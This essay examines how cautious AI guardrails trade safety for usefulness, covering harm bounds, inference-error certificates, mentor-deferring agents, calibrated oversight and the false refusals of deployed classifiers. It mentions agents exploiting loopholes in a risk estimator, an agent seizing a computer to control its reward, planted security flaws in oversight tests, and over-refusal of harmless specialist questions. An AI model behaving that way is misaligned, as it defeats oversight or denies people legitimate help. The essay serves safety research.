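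Coupling methods can put a numerical bound on the remaining error. They run pairs of chains with linked random choices and calculate the bound from the time the chains take to meet. According to *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2025), tools that assess a chain's convergence directly have mostly used total variation or the similar Wasserstein distance. Coupling bounds suit a posterior average with a fairly generous threshold, but the worst-case rule needs a total variation well below 0.00005. If the bound is the share of pairs that have not yet met, showing that it is below 0.00005 takes about 60,000 pairs, all of which must meet in time. Even then, pairs that all start in the same mode can meet quickly without visiting another mode.

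Research on log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, provides limits on density ratios. *Thin-shell stability of Gaussian cooling* (2026) defines the Rényi-infinity divergence as the logarithm of the largest ratio between two densities. In an example from *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (2026), the ratio between a simple starting distribution and the target is at most 3^(d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions that is about 7 × 10^23. If this limit held in both directions, a worst-case guardrail would need only about 6 to 12 times as many harmless trials, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of the limit. But the limit applies only to overweighting, and a posterior divided between "safe" and "dangerous" theories is unlikely to have a single peak.

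Amortized inference is the fastest method and currently the hardest to certify. *Posterior SBC* (2025) states that amortized inference has no diagnostics comparable to the convergence checks for MCMC. The paper proposes a calibration check that requires almost no extra computation once the network is trained, but it tests the approximation statistically and doesn't bound its error for every theory.

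GFlowNets, an amortized method that Bengio helped develop, come closer to making only the kind of error a guardrail can tolerate. They train a network to build an object, such as a theory, step by step, with a probability proportional to a chosen score. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the networks' training losses to the mismatch between their output and the target. One loss, trajectory balance, is a squared difference of logarithms, so it measures errors as factors. But training minimises the average loss, which can be as low as 0.01 even if a theory that turns up once in 10,000 samples is underweighted by a factor of 22,000.

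Some explicit problems allow rigorous upper and lower bounds. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) calculates such bounds on the posteriors of programs that make random choices. It also describes how earlier bounds of this kind exposed wrong results from Pyro, a widely used inference tool. If the lower bound on each theory's weight is above zero, it limits how much the theory can be underweighted, and the designer can lower the cut-off to match. A company could perhaps do this for a small model of its backup procedure, but not for a neural network's model of the world.

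*Grand Challenges in Bayesian Computation* (2024), based on a survey of specialists, lists tight, computable bounds on approximation error as an open problem. Work in 2025 and 2026 clarified the obstacles and solved some special cases. There appears to be no general method for certifying that an approximation never underweights a theory by more than a stated factor, the guarantee that the worst-case rule could most easily use. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

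### Margins on top of margins

A real guardrail would contain several approximations, each perhaps handled by a different team. Suppose five teams at the company each add a threefold margin to the estimated harm, for example to cover errors in the simulator or ambiguity about what counts as a lost file. Together, these margins divide the threshold by 243. If the original threshold was one in 10,000, the number of harmless trials required rises from 100,000 to 24 million. Five threefold margins on the theories' weights would add only about 55 per cent to the original number of trials, because the margins' logarithms add up.

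Environmental regulators have had the same problem. Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, estimates risks by multiplying figures such as the concentration of a chemical, how much of it people take in and how long they are exposed. Its guidance was to estimate a "reasonable maximum" exposure. *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments* (Burmaster and Harris, 1993) used simulation to show that combining several cautious inputs can produce an estimate far more extreme than a reasonable maximum.

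A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the inputs are independent, their logarithms follow bell curves of equal width, and the assessor sets each input at a level that its true value has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

| Cautious inputs multiplied together | Chance that the true product is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 450 |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million |

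An assessor who wanted 95 per cent confidence in the final answer could use a much smaller margin by combining the uncertainties first and adding one margin at the end. If three inputs each need a tenfold margin, multiplying them gives a margin of 1,000, while a joint margin for the same confidence is only about 54. With the joint margin, a guardrail would need about 18 times fewer harmless trials.

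This saving depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Calculating a joint margin requires a probability distribution for each error, but a worst-case certificate provides only a limit. The errors may also be correlated. If one neural network estimates both the weights and the harm, a single mistake could make both estimates too low. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all three inputs exceed their cautious values together 5 per cent of the time, and the full margin of 1,000 is necessary.

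Nichols and Zeckhauser (1988), in *The Perils of Prudence*, object instead that cautious estimates distort comparisons between risks. Regulators who compare upper bounds will tend to focus on the most uncertain risks, even when better-understood ones are more dangerous. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend estimating risks as accurately as possible and allowing for caution openly, when deciding what to do.

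A guardrail can make the same mistake. Suppose the company can tidy its files with either of two commands. People have used the old one for years and know that it destroys a file once in 2,000 uses. The best estimate for the new one is once in 100,000 uses, but a hundredfold margin for errors raises its bound to one in 1,000. With a threshold of one in 1,500, the guardrail allows the old command and blocks the new one, although the old one is probably 50 times as dangerous. Margins for inference error can therefore reduce safety as well as usefulness when the agent has to do the job one way or the other.

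Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guardrail compares an output with abstaining, so it needs margins for two estimates. Suppose it withholds any output that would multiply the odds of harm by more than ten, and each estimate of the odds can be wrong by a factor of two. The ratio of the estimates can then be wrong by a factor of four, so the guardrail has to withhold any output with a computed ratio above 2.5. If each estimate can be wrong by a factor of 3.2, it has to withhold anything that looks even slightly riskier than abstaining. These margins may be too pessimistic, because errors common to both estimates would cancel, but a designer would have to show that the errors do cancel.

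### Relying on measured errors

A developer could reasonably reply that certified limits exaggerate the problem. *Self-Certifying Transport MCMC via Dual Spectral-Gap Certificates* (2026) gives this some support. It tests certificates for MCMC in which a neural network learns to propose good samples. The rigorous certificate depends on the full range of the mismatch between the network's proposals and the target distribution, but the central 99 per cent of the mismatch covered only 3 to 11 per cent of that range, and rare outliers accounted for the rest. The paper concludes that worst-case certificates may substantially underestimate the quality of such a system.

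It also offers a second certificate, which concentrates on the central part. In a test with a deliberately poor network, this certificate separated good from bad by a factor of 10 to 13. A common informal check, the share of proposals that the algorithm accepted, differed by a factor of only 1.15. Designers therefore have an alternative to both an overly strict certificate and guesswork. But the method may still need more powerful networks for real data with 30 or more dimensions, and a guardrail's theories would probably have far more.

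Ignoring the outlying 1 per cent may be acceptable for a posterior average with a moderate threshold, but it defeats the purpose of the worst-case rule. That rule has to take the true theory into account even if its weight has fallen to 0.00005, and 1 per cent is 200 times that. The outliers that make the strict certificate look unreasonable could therefore include the theory that the hospital most needs to consider.

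Direct measurements of amortized inference are similarly mixed. In *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025), a network's posterior overlapped almost perfectly with the MCMC result on a typical data set. On two other data sets the network could not provide a precise posterior, and on another its answer could be corrected by reweighting the samples. Some biased posteriors had little effect on the final classification because the two states in the model were easy to tell apart. Bias might also have little effect on a guardrail's decision when an action is far safer or far more dangerous than the threshold, but close to the threshold a small bias can change the decision.

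These comparisons need a trustworthy reference answer. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) points out that the exact posterior is unavailable for almost any real simulator, so developers have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether stated 90 per cent intervals contain the right answer about 90 per cent of the time. A guardrail's developers could measure its errors exactly on small problems like the bandit, but they would then have to assume that errors stay similar in a space too large to check.

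Relying on measurements also weakens the guarantee, which then covers only the kinds of action tested instead of every action at every moment. Showing that the guardrail seriously underestimates harm in fewer than one case in a million takes about 3 million exact comparisons without a failure. Bengio and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their 2026 paper, where they show only that overconfident predictions become rare among the questions the system actually receives.

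Errors that are rare among all possible commands can become common among those an agent chooses. If one command in a million is dangerous but wrongly passes the guardrail, an agent that considers 10 million commands will have about ten such commands to choose from. It may choose one without intending any harm, since training that rewards results may favour whatever passes the guardrail. In their first paper, Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. A developer would therefore have to measure errors on actions that an agent has searched for, and again whenever the agent improves.

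How much protection the company loses depends on whether a failure happens once or can recur. If the developers are 99 per cent sure that an approximation is good enough everywhere, they can add the remaining 1 per cent to the failure allowance, raising it from 5 to 6 per cent for the system's whole life. If they know only that each clean-up has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious inference error, the risk builds up with use, as it does under a fixed harm threshold. Measured error rates usually describe this recurring risk. They may be enough to decide how cautious to be about frequent, repairable losses, where the company can adjust the guardrail as losses occur, but they cannot replace a certificate for a loss that must never happen.

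## Mentors, safe baselines and calibrated caution

More trials and better inference would reduce false blocks, but either may be infeasible. Designers can also give a cautious system something to rely on besides its theories: a person who takes over hard decisions, an action that people already know is safe, a record of how often harm has occurred, or an estimate of what will happen if the system does nothing. Each can recover some usefulness but has its own drawbacks.

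### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

A mentor can take actions that a guardrail forbids, which gives the system evidence it cannot collect itself. Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent around this. At every step, the agent first makes a cautious plan. It takes the top-ranked models that together hold a share, beta, of the posterior weight, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. That worst-case reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the plan's pessimistic value.

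The agent then decides whether to follow the plan or defer to the mentor. It keeps a separate set of weighted models of how the mentor chooses actions, which it updates only when the mentor acts. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. The agent defers if this reward is higher than the pessimistic value plus a random positive number, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

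Suppose the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, as in an example from Cohen and Hutter. If the mentor's value is 0.8 and the plan's is 0.2, the agent defers 30 per cent of the time. If the plan's value rises to 0.78, the agent defers 1 per cent of the time. The agent always defers if its plan is worth nothing. Otherwise, it acts on its own at least half the time, because no value exceeds 1.

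A plan is worth nothing if, under one of the altered theories from the safety proof, it would cause an event that ends all rewards. Cohen and Hutter assume that the real rewards never fall below some small positive amount, so that the mentor does not have to take over forever.

They also assume that the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's cautious policy is in the long run at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. Over time, every theory either comes to agree with the truth about what the agent will observe or loses its weight. The most pessimistic theory in the set therefore becomes accurate about familiar behaviour, and caution about it stops reducing the reward.

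The agent can do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However close beta is to 1, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. The agent improves here by doing more often what the mentor already does. They also prove that, as beta approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take, provided its models are rich enough for it to recognise such actions. For example, if an administrator compresses some old logs and leaves others alone, the agent may learn to compress all of them. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't merge two databases if no administrator has ever done so, however much space that would save.

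None of these results limits how long the improvement could take. Cohen and Hutter would prefer finite bounds, but the only ones they know of for agents in such general environments are on prediction errors. Bounds on lost reward are impossible in these environments because an agent can fall into a trap it had no way to foresee. A company that installed this agent would know that deferring eventually becomes rare, but not how soon.

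The theorems do give a figure for how pessimistic the agent must be. The chance that it causes a given unprecedented event is at most

(1 − beta) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true theory and c is the weight, relative to the true theory, of the altered theory in which the event ends all rewards. Suppose that data from the mentor have already raised w to one half, and that the altered theory takes ten more bits to describe than the true one, so c is 1/1,024. Keeping the chance below 5 per cent then requires a beta above 99.997 per cent. If the altered theory takes 20 more bits, beta must be above 99.999997 per cent. With a beta of 95 per cent, the formula gives a limit far above 1 in both cases and guarantees nothing.

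Cohen has said that he is unsure how useful such an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe, and that it might never become much better than humans. A more pessimistic agent would also need more observations before it started to act.

He suspects, however, that a much lower beta would prevent some of the worst behaviour. Suppose an agent considers two theories about its reward. The first is that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and the second is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that mainly believed the second theory might try to seize the computer. But if the first theory remains in the set, seizing the computer has a low pessimistic value, because it would make the operators unhappy. A moderate beta is probably enough to keep such an obvious theory in the set. The argument is less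 reassuring about dangers that only an obscure theory predicts, which are the ones designers most want a worst-case rule to guard against.

### Can an agent stop asking?

Other researchers have found limits that apply in finite time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that faces a series of situations and, in each one, either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking.

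They replace the prior over theories with the assumption that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible increase in danger is proportional to the distance between them. The agent doesn't need to compute a posterior, so it avoids the inference errors that come with approximating one.

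Even with this help, they prove that an agent whose questions become rare is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided. They divide the situations into many groups and choose the safe action in each group independently, so the agent learns nothing about one group from advice about another. The agent never asks about most groups, so it has to guess which action is safe in them.

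Suppose a company's system performs a million clean-ups, spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of file, and must choose between two commands each time. It asks 1,000 questions of an administrator who would always choose correctly. That leaves at least 9,000 kinds of file it hasn't asked about, and it guesses wrongly for about half of them. Each wrong guess has at most a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average chance is one in 40,000. But the system makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of finishing without a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

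The system fails because the administrator's habits follow no pattern it could learn. If the administrator archives every file older than a certain number of days, the system only has to discover that number. Plaut and colleagues prove that, when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in a standard technical sense, both the chance of extra catastrophes and the share of decisions on which the system must ask the mentor approach zero as the number of decisions grows. The conditions are stricter when an adversary chooses the exact situations than when they are partly random.

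Their algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It asks the mentor at random intervals and lowers the weights of candidates that predicted the wrong answer. At other times, it draws a candidate by weight and follows it, but asks the mentor instead if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the candidate recommends. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each remaining mistake from being very dangerous.

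Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must earn rewards in a world where some actions have permanent effects. In their example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. On its own, the agent cannot tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt. They prove that, with a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average loss of reward per step compared with the mentor approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The result covers infinitely many possible situations, and they believe it may be the first of its kind.

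It also closes a gap in the older guarantee. Cohen and Hutter compare their agent with what the mentor would achieve *from the agent's current position*. An agent that had already ruined its prospects could meet that standard, because by then the mentor could do no better. Only a separate safety theorem in their work protects against such early ruin. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same position and count everything that follows.

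The drawback is a large number of questions when situations differ in many ways. When n numbers describe a situation, the proven limit on questions grows as the number of decisions raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table shows what this implies if the other factors in the limit all equal 1, though some of them also grow quickly with n.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of a million decisions that may need a question | Decisions before the share falls to 10% |
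|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

With ten numbers and one minute per question, answering would take about 8,900 hours per million decisions. This is an upper limit, and real agents may ask far fewer questions. The travel agent's imitator in Cohen and colleagues' experiment needed only a tiny fraction of the maximum number of questions in the proof. But nobody can promise this in advance to a company deciding whether to buy such a system.

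This method depends heavily on how well the agent judges similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will treat the two spots as nearly the same and may not ask for help. The agent needs to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, though it doesn't need a full description of every situation. The method fails if its measure of distance omits a difference that matters, just as a worst-case rule fails if its plausible set omits the true theory.

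The mentor also has to be safe. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application altogether if no such mentor exists. The mentor's role also matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise that an agent's complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if that person would never carry it out themselves. An administrator who performs difficult clean-ups is therefore a better safeguard than one who only approves the system's plans, but spends more time on each clean-up.

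### Saving up for experiments

Sometimes people can offer a safe default instead of a mentor. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company whose website already earns a steady income. The company wants to test other designs but cannot afford to let its revenue fall more than 10 per cent below the usual level at any time. If each design is treated as an arm of a slot machine, the current design has a known average reward and the alternatives have unknown ones.

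A simple method, BudgetFirst, uses the current design until it has saved enough to cover the worst losses that later experiments could cause. Wu and colleagues propose a better one, Conservative UCB. It identifies the design that could plausibly be the best, then cautiously estimates total revenue if it tries that design next. If the estimate is above 90 per cent of what the current design would have earned, the method tries that design. Otherwise it uses the current design for another round, which adds to its savings.

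Regret measures the loss of usefulness as the reward forgone compared with always using the best design. Without a safety constraint, regret grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the number of alternatives. Conservative UCB adds a term proportional to the number of alternatives divided by the permitted loss per round. This term barely grows with time, so it becomes small compared with the regret from learning. BudgetFirst instead divides the whole regret by the permitted loss per round.

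The following table gives rough figures, assuming four alternatives, a current design that earns 0.5 per round, and a million rounds. The figures leave out constants and logarithms, which would raise them considerably. Calculated the same way, learning without a constraint loses about 2,000 units of reward.

| Permitted loss | Rounds before BudgetFirst experiments | Extra reward lost by Conservative UCB |
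|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40,000 | 80 |
| 1% | 400,000 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 8,000 |

With a permitted loss of 0.1 per cent, BudgetFirst would use the current design for all million rounds. Conservative UCB would still learn, but most of its losses would come from the safety constraint. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this extra loss in the worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors. When the permitted loss was 10 per cent, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as an unconstrained algorithm in simulations with one alternative slightly better than the default and three slightly worse.

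Safety adds more to the regret bound if an adversary can choose the rewards. The extra term is then inversely proportional to the square of the permitted loss, so making the permitted loss ten times smaller makes the term 100 times larger. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

This approach suits revenue, because a good month can make up for a bad one, but it suits irreversible harm much less well. Treating 99 patients safely does not justify a hospital performing a dangerous experiment on the hundredth. For irreversible harm, each action has to satisfy the limit by itself.

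The Safe-LUCB algorithm, which Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis published in 2019, is for problems where the reward and danger of an action both depend linearly on its features, but the learner does not know the exact relationship. The algorithm starts with a small set of actions known to be safe, tries them at random, and uses the results to work out which other actions are safe. This works only because every action follows the same linear rule, so trying safe actions provides evidence about riskier ones.

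The amount of reward lost depends on how close the best safe action is to the safety limit. If there is a gap, the learner can stop its initial exploration once its uncertainty is smaller than the gap. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does without a safety constraint. If the best action lies exactly on the limit, the learner can never be certain it is safe and has to settle for slightly worse actions. Regret then grows roughly with the number of rounds to the power of two thirds. Over a million rounds, these rates give about 1,000 and 10,000 units of lost reward, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

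The higher rate follows from a short calculation. After n rounds of exploration, the uncertainty is about 1/√n, so the learner must stay about that far from the limit. Over T rounds, staying back loses about T/√n in reward, and the exploration itself loses about n. The total loss is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). A harm guardrail has the same difficulty with actions whose true risk is close to the threshold.

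### Adjusting caution to a target

All the methods so far set the level of caution in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts it according to how much harm occurs. An AI agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. One action is a baseline that people assume is safe, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score every action. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline. The system multiplies each action's penalty by a weight, subtracts the result from the action's usefulness score, and chooses the action with the highest result.

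After each decision, the system observes whether harm occurred and changes the weight by a step size multiplied by the difference between the actual harm and a target rate. With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action, which matches the target of one harmful action in 20.

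Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm cannot stay above the target. If the weight is high enough, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the system always chooses the baseline. Harm then stops, so the weight cannot keep rising. The weight tracks how far total harm has exceeded the target, so this excess is also limited, and the average harm after t decisions is at most the target plus a constant divided by t. For example, if a weight of 3 is enough to make the system always choose the baseline, and the weight starts at zero with a step size of 0.3, the average can exceed the target by at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and 0.04 after 30,000.

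This guarantee needs no prior, no plausible set and no exact posterior, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It therefore avoids most of the difficulties that make a pessimistic harm bound reduce usefulness so much. But it limits only the average rate of harm over many decisions, not the risk of any single decision.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems. A coding agent proposed three solutions to each, and the one it spent most effort on had a 50 per cent chance of containing a deliberate security flaw. The one it spent least effort on was the baseline and never contained a deliberate flaw. Weaker models reviewed the solutions without knowing which flaws to look for. Overman and Bayati also tested the method in text-based adventure games where a player can gain rewards by lying, stealing or hurting others. There the baseline was the available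 action with the fewest ethical violations, and only avoidable violations counted as harm. The table includes results from one of these games.

| Setting | Deliberately flawed solutions chosen | Software problems solved | Avoidable violations in the game | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
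| 15% target | 14.0% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method kept harm close to its targets in both settings, but it recovered very different amounts of usefulness. In the game, a 15 per cent target cut violations by about 40 per cent without reducing the reward. For the software problems, a 5 per cent target recovered only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points between the baseline and no oversight. That comparison is a little unfair, because the figure without oversight includes flawed solutions that passed the tests but that nobody would want to use. The game rewards also varied a lot across only ten runs.

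Some of the lost usefulness may come from how the penalty counts any difference from the baseline, whether the overseers think an action is more dangerous or safer. If an overseer scores a thorough solution three points better than a minimal one, the thorough solution's penalty increases as much as if the overseer had scored it three points worse. A penalty that counted only unfavourable differences might block fewer good solutions, but the method would then need another way to exclude harmful ones that the overseers scored favourably. The current penalty, whatever its weight, also cannot exclude a harmful action that every overseer scores exactly the same as the baseline.

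The method adapted well when conditions changed. In another test, the chance of a flawed solution jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. The method kept the rate of flawed choices within about two percentage points of the target, while the rate under a rival method based on majority voting rose far above it. A fixed threshold does not adjust after failures in this way.

However, a system can only adjust to harm it detects. Overman and Bayati knew which solutions in the experiment were flawed, but in real use a security flaw might stay hidden for years. They show that delays and random errors in the feedback weaken the guarantee only slightly, but consistently missing harm is a bigger problem. A system that detects only half of its harmful actions will keep the detected ones to 5 per cent and may allow 10 per cent in total.

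Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. Suppose the file company sets a target of one destroyed file per 100 million clean-ups. If the weight starts at zero, the system ignores its overseers until it has destroyed a file. The company can instead start with a weight so high that the average never exceeds the target. But each harmless clean-up then lowers the weight by only one hundred-millionth of a step, so the system uses only the baseline for the first 100 million clean-ups. As with a harm threshold, halving the rate of harm that the company will accept doubles the wait.

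### Compared with doing nothing

Conservative UCB and the calibrated method both assume that the baseline is acceptable. A fixed harm threshold implicitly makes a similar assumption, because it applies only to the actions a system proposes and not to inaction. Suppose a patient with a severe infection has a 30 per cent chance of dying without treatment and a 5 per cent chance with an antibiotic. A guardrail with a 1 per cent threshold would block the antibiotic and leave the patient six times as likely to die.

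The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 can avoid this mistake. It compares the predicted log-odds of harm if an output is released with those if it is withheld, and withholds the output if releasing it would increase them by at least a set amount. Any reduction counts as zero. Both predictions concern what the decision would *cause*, so they include the output's effects on its readers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank.

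The antibiotic lowers the odds of death, so its score is zero and it passes any trigger above zero. The trigger has to be above zero because otherwise the guardrail would withhold every output, including those that save lives. The guardrail does not favour outputs that prevent more harm. A drug that reduced the risk from 30 per cent to 29 would also score zero and pass. The guardrail lets through outputs that prevent harm, but it does not make the system look for them. If the system never proposed a treatment, the guardrail would have nothing to release.

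Their guardrail averages over theories, but a designer could make the same comparison within each theory and keep the worst result. Suppose the patient might be allergic, and that an allergy would make the antibiotic raise the risk of death from 30 to 35 per cent, increasing the odds of death by about a quarter. If this guardrail blocked treatments that at least doubled the odds, it would allow the antibiotic under every theory, whereas a worst-case rule would block it because 35 per cent exceeds the 1 per cent threshold. Comparing within each theory would preserve most of the protection against a neglected theory while removing some of the most harmful false blocks.

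Comparing odds makes the guardrail more permissive when inaction is already dangerous. If the guardrail blocks only outputs that at least triple the odds of harm, an allowed output can raise a risk of one in a million to nearly three in a million, or a risk of 50 per cent to nearly 75 per cent. The second increase in probability is more than 100,000 times as large as the first. Designers might therefore want to limit the increase in probability as well as the increase in odds.

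Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten outputs each multiply the odds of harm by 1.5, each stays below a trigger of 2, but together they multiply the odds by about 58. When the guardrail checks the tenth output, the first nine have made withholding it more dangerous too. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the harm from the whole deployment, compared with always abstaining. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose deployment would exceed this limit, but the argument depends on assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are and whether training makes them more common.

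Whether withholding an answer is the cautious choice can depend on the circumstances. For example, a father might ask an AI system that answers calls to a poison centre whether to make his daughter vomit after she has swallowed drain cleaner. If the system can pass the call to a nurse, withholding an answer is safe, and the guardrail can be strict. But if the system withholds an answer at three in the morning, when no nurse is available, the father has to guess, and making her vomit could burn her throat a second time. The comparison can account for the higher risk of withholding at night, but only if the system knows whether anyone is there to take the call.

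A good mentor makes this kind of guardrail less likely to release an output, because the alternative to releasing it is safer. That is usually the right result, but it means that the share of decisions passed to people depends on how good those people are as well as how reliable the system is. If a company improved its support staff, its AI system might defer to them more often.

Sometimes neither answering nor staying silent is safe. An autopilot that loses engine power, for example, cannot wait for more evidence. Overman and Bayati's game experiment suggests one way to choose the conservative default that Bengio and colleagues call for. The system would compare each action with the least harmful one available and count only the avoidable harm. The autopilot could then glide towards the nearest runway even if the chance of a crash were far above any fixed threshold. Someone still has to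 estimate which action is least harmful, and large margins for uncertainty can distort that comparison, as they did with the company's old and new commands.

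## Whether very cautious systems would be adopted

Mentors, safe baselines and calibration can recover some of the usefulness that caution takes away, but somebody still has to accept the rest of the loss. A sceptic could argue that nobody will:

1. An AI system deserves trust in serious matters only if it is extremely cautious.
2. A system that cautious blocks or delays a lot of valuable work.
3. Developers and users choose the system that performs best.
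4. Nothing else makes up for the lost work.

If these premises are all true of the same jobs, developers and users will not adopt systems cautious enough to deserve trust. But each premise is most convincing about a different kind of job.

### How much caution does trust require?

The arithmetic supports demanding extreme caution when harm is irreversible. The company that tidies its servers needs a harm threshold near one in 100 million, and margins for inference error lower it further.

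Mistakes are easier to fix in most work. If a travel assistant books the wrong hotel, the customer can usually cancel. Bengio and colleagues let people's tolerance for risk determine which actions a guardrail allows, and they think trustworthy AI is needed most where the stakes are high, as in medical treatment or war. A threshold that allows more risk also requires far fewer harmless trials. Cohen suspects that even moderate pessimism would prevent some of the worst behaviour.

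But few people want a mathematical guarantee for a system that books hotels. The guarantee is most valuable where the permitted risk is lowest, so a generous threshold mainly helps in jobs where ordinary testing would be enough. The premise holds for the jobs for which researchers proposed harm bounds, even if not for most others.

People also trust things on much weaker evidence than a guarantee. Passengers rode in Waymo's driverless cars long before the cars had driven far enough to show that they caused no more deaths per mile than human drivers. This supports the sceptic's doubt that very cautious systems would be adopted, because if customers will trust a system without a guarantee, a developer who offers one gets little in return for the work the guarantee blocks.

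### What false blocks cost in deployed guardrails

No company appears to have deployed a worst-case harm bound, so the evidence about lost work comes from trained classifiers, which are neural networks that learn from examples to recognise harmful requests or answers. These classifiers have no plausible set and carry no guarantee. Their record shows how false blocks affect users, but not how often a worst-case bound would block.

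Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on the drawbacks of two generations of its "constitutional classifiers". It trains these classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| Version | Refusals of harmless queries | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
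| First (2025) | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Latest | 0.05% | about 1% |

In a million harmless queries, the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers would cause about 3,800 extra refusals, and the latest version refuses about 500. The first version's increase was too small to be statistically significant, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the post that announced it.

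Most of the saving in computing came from checking in two stages. A test that takes very little computing screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first test because each leads to a second check instead of a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the latest version, reports that the whole system needs one-fortieth as much computing as the team's baseline, a single classifier that examined each exchange in context.

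These averages cover all Claude users, most of whom presumably never ask about anything that resembles a weapon, so they understate how often specialists were refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for language models, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. A chemist with equally hard questions would have met an extra refusal about once in four queries, compared with about once in 260 for an ordinary user.

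The paper attributes these mistakes mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. A larger model would probably help a worst-case guardrail less, because even if it estimated the harm under each theory more accurately, the guardrail would still act on the highest estimate.

Stricter checking can also reduce usefulness much more than it improves safety. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look suspicious, such as some medical and legal questions. The guardrails included general-purpose language models with three kinds of instructions: a short list of forbidden topics, detailed definitions of each topic, and the definitions plus a demand to reason step by step. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false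 alarms in a single number. If one set contained only harmful requests and another only harmless ones, the scores of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on those two sets imply roughly these error rates.

| Instructions | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Delay on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 14% | 7% | 0.6 seconds |
| Detailed definitions | 6% | 8% | 0.4 seconds |
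| Step-by-step reasoning | 3% | 30% | 1.8 seconds |

Detailed definitions more than halved the misses and hardly increased the false alarms. Step-by-step reasoning halved the misses again, but the model then flagged almost a third of the harmless requests. Going from the short list to step-by-step reasoning raised the false-alarm rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o only from about 5 to 8 per cent, so the increase in false alarms from stricter screening varied greatly even between models of the same generation.

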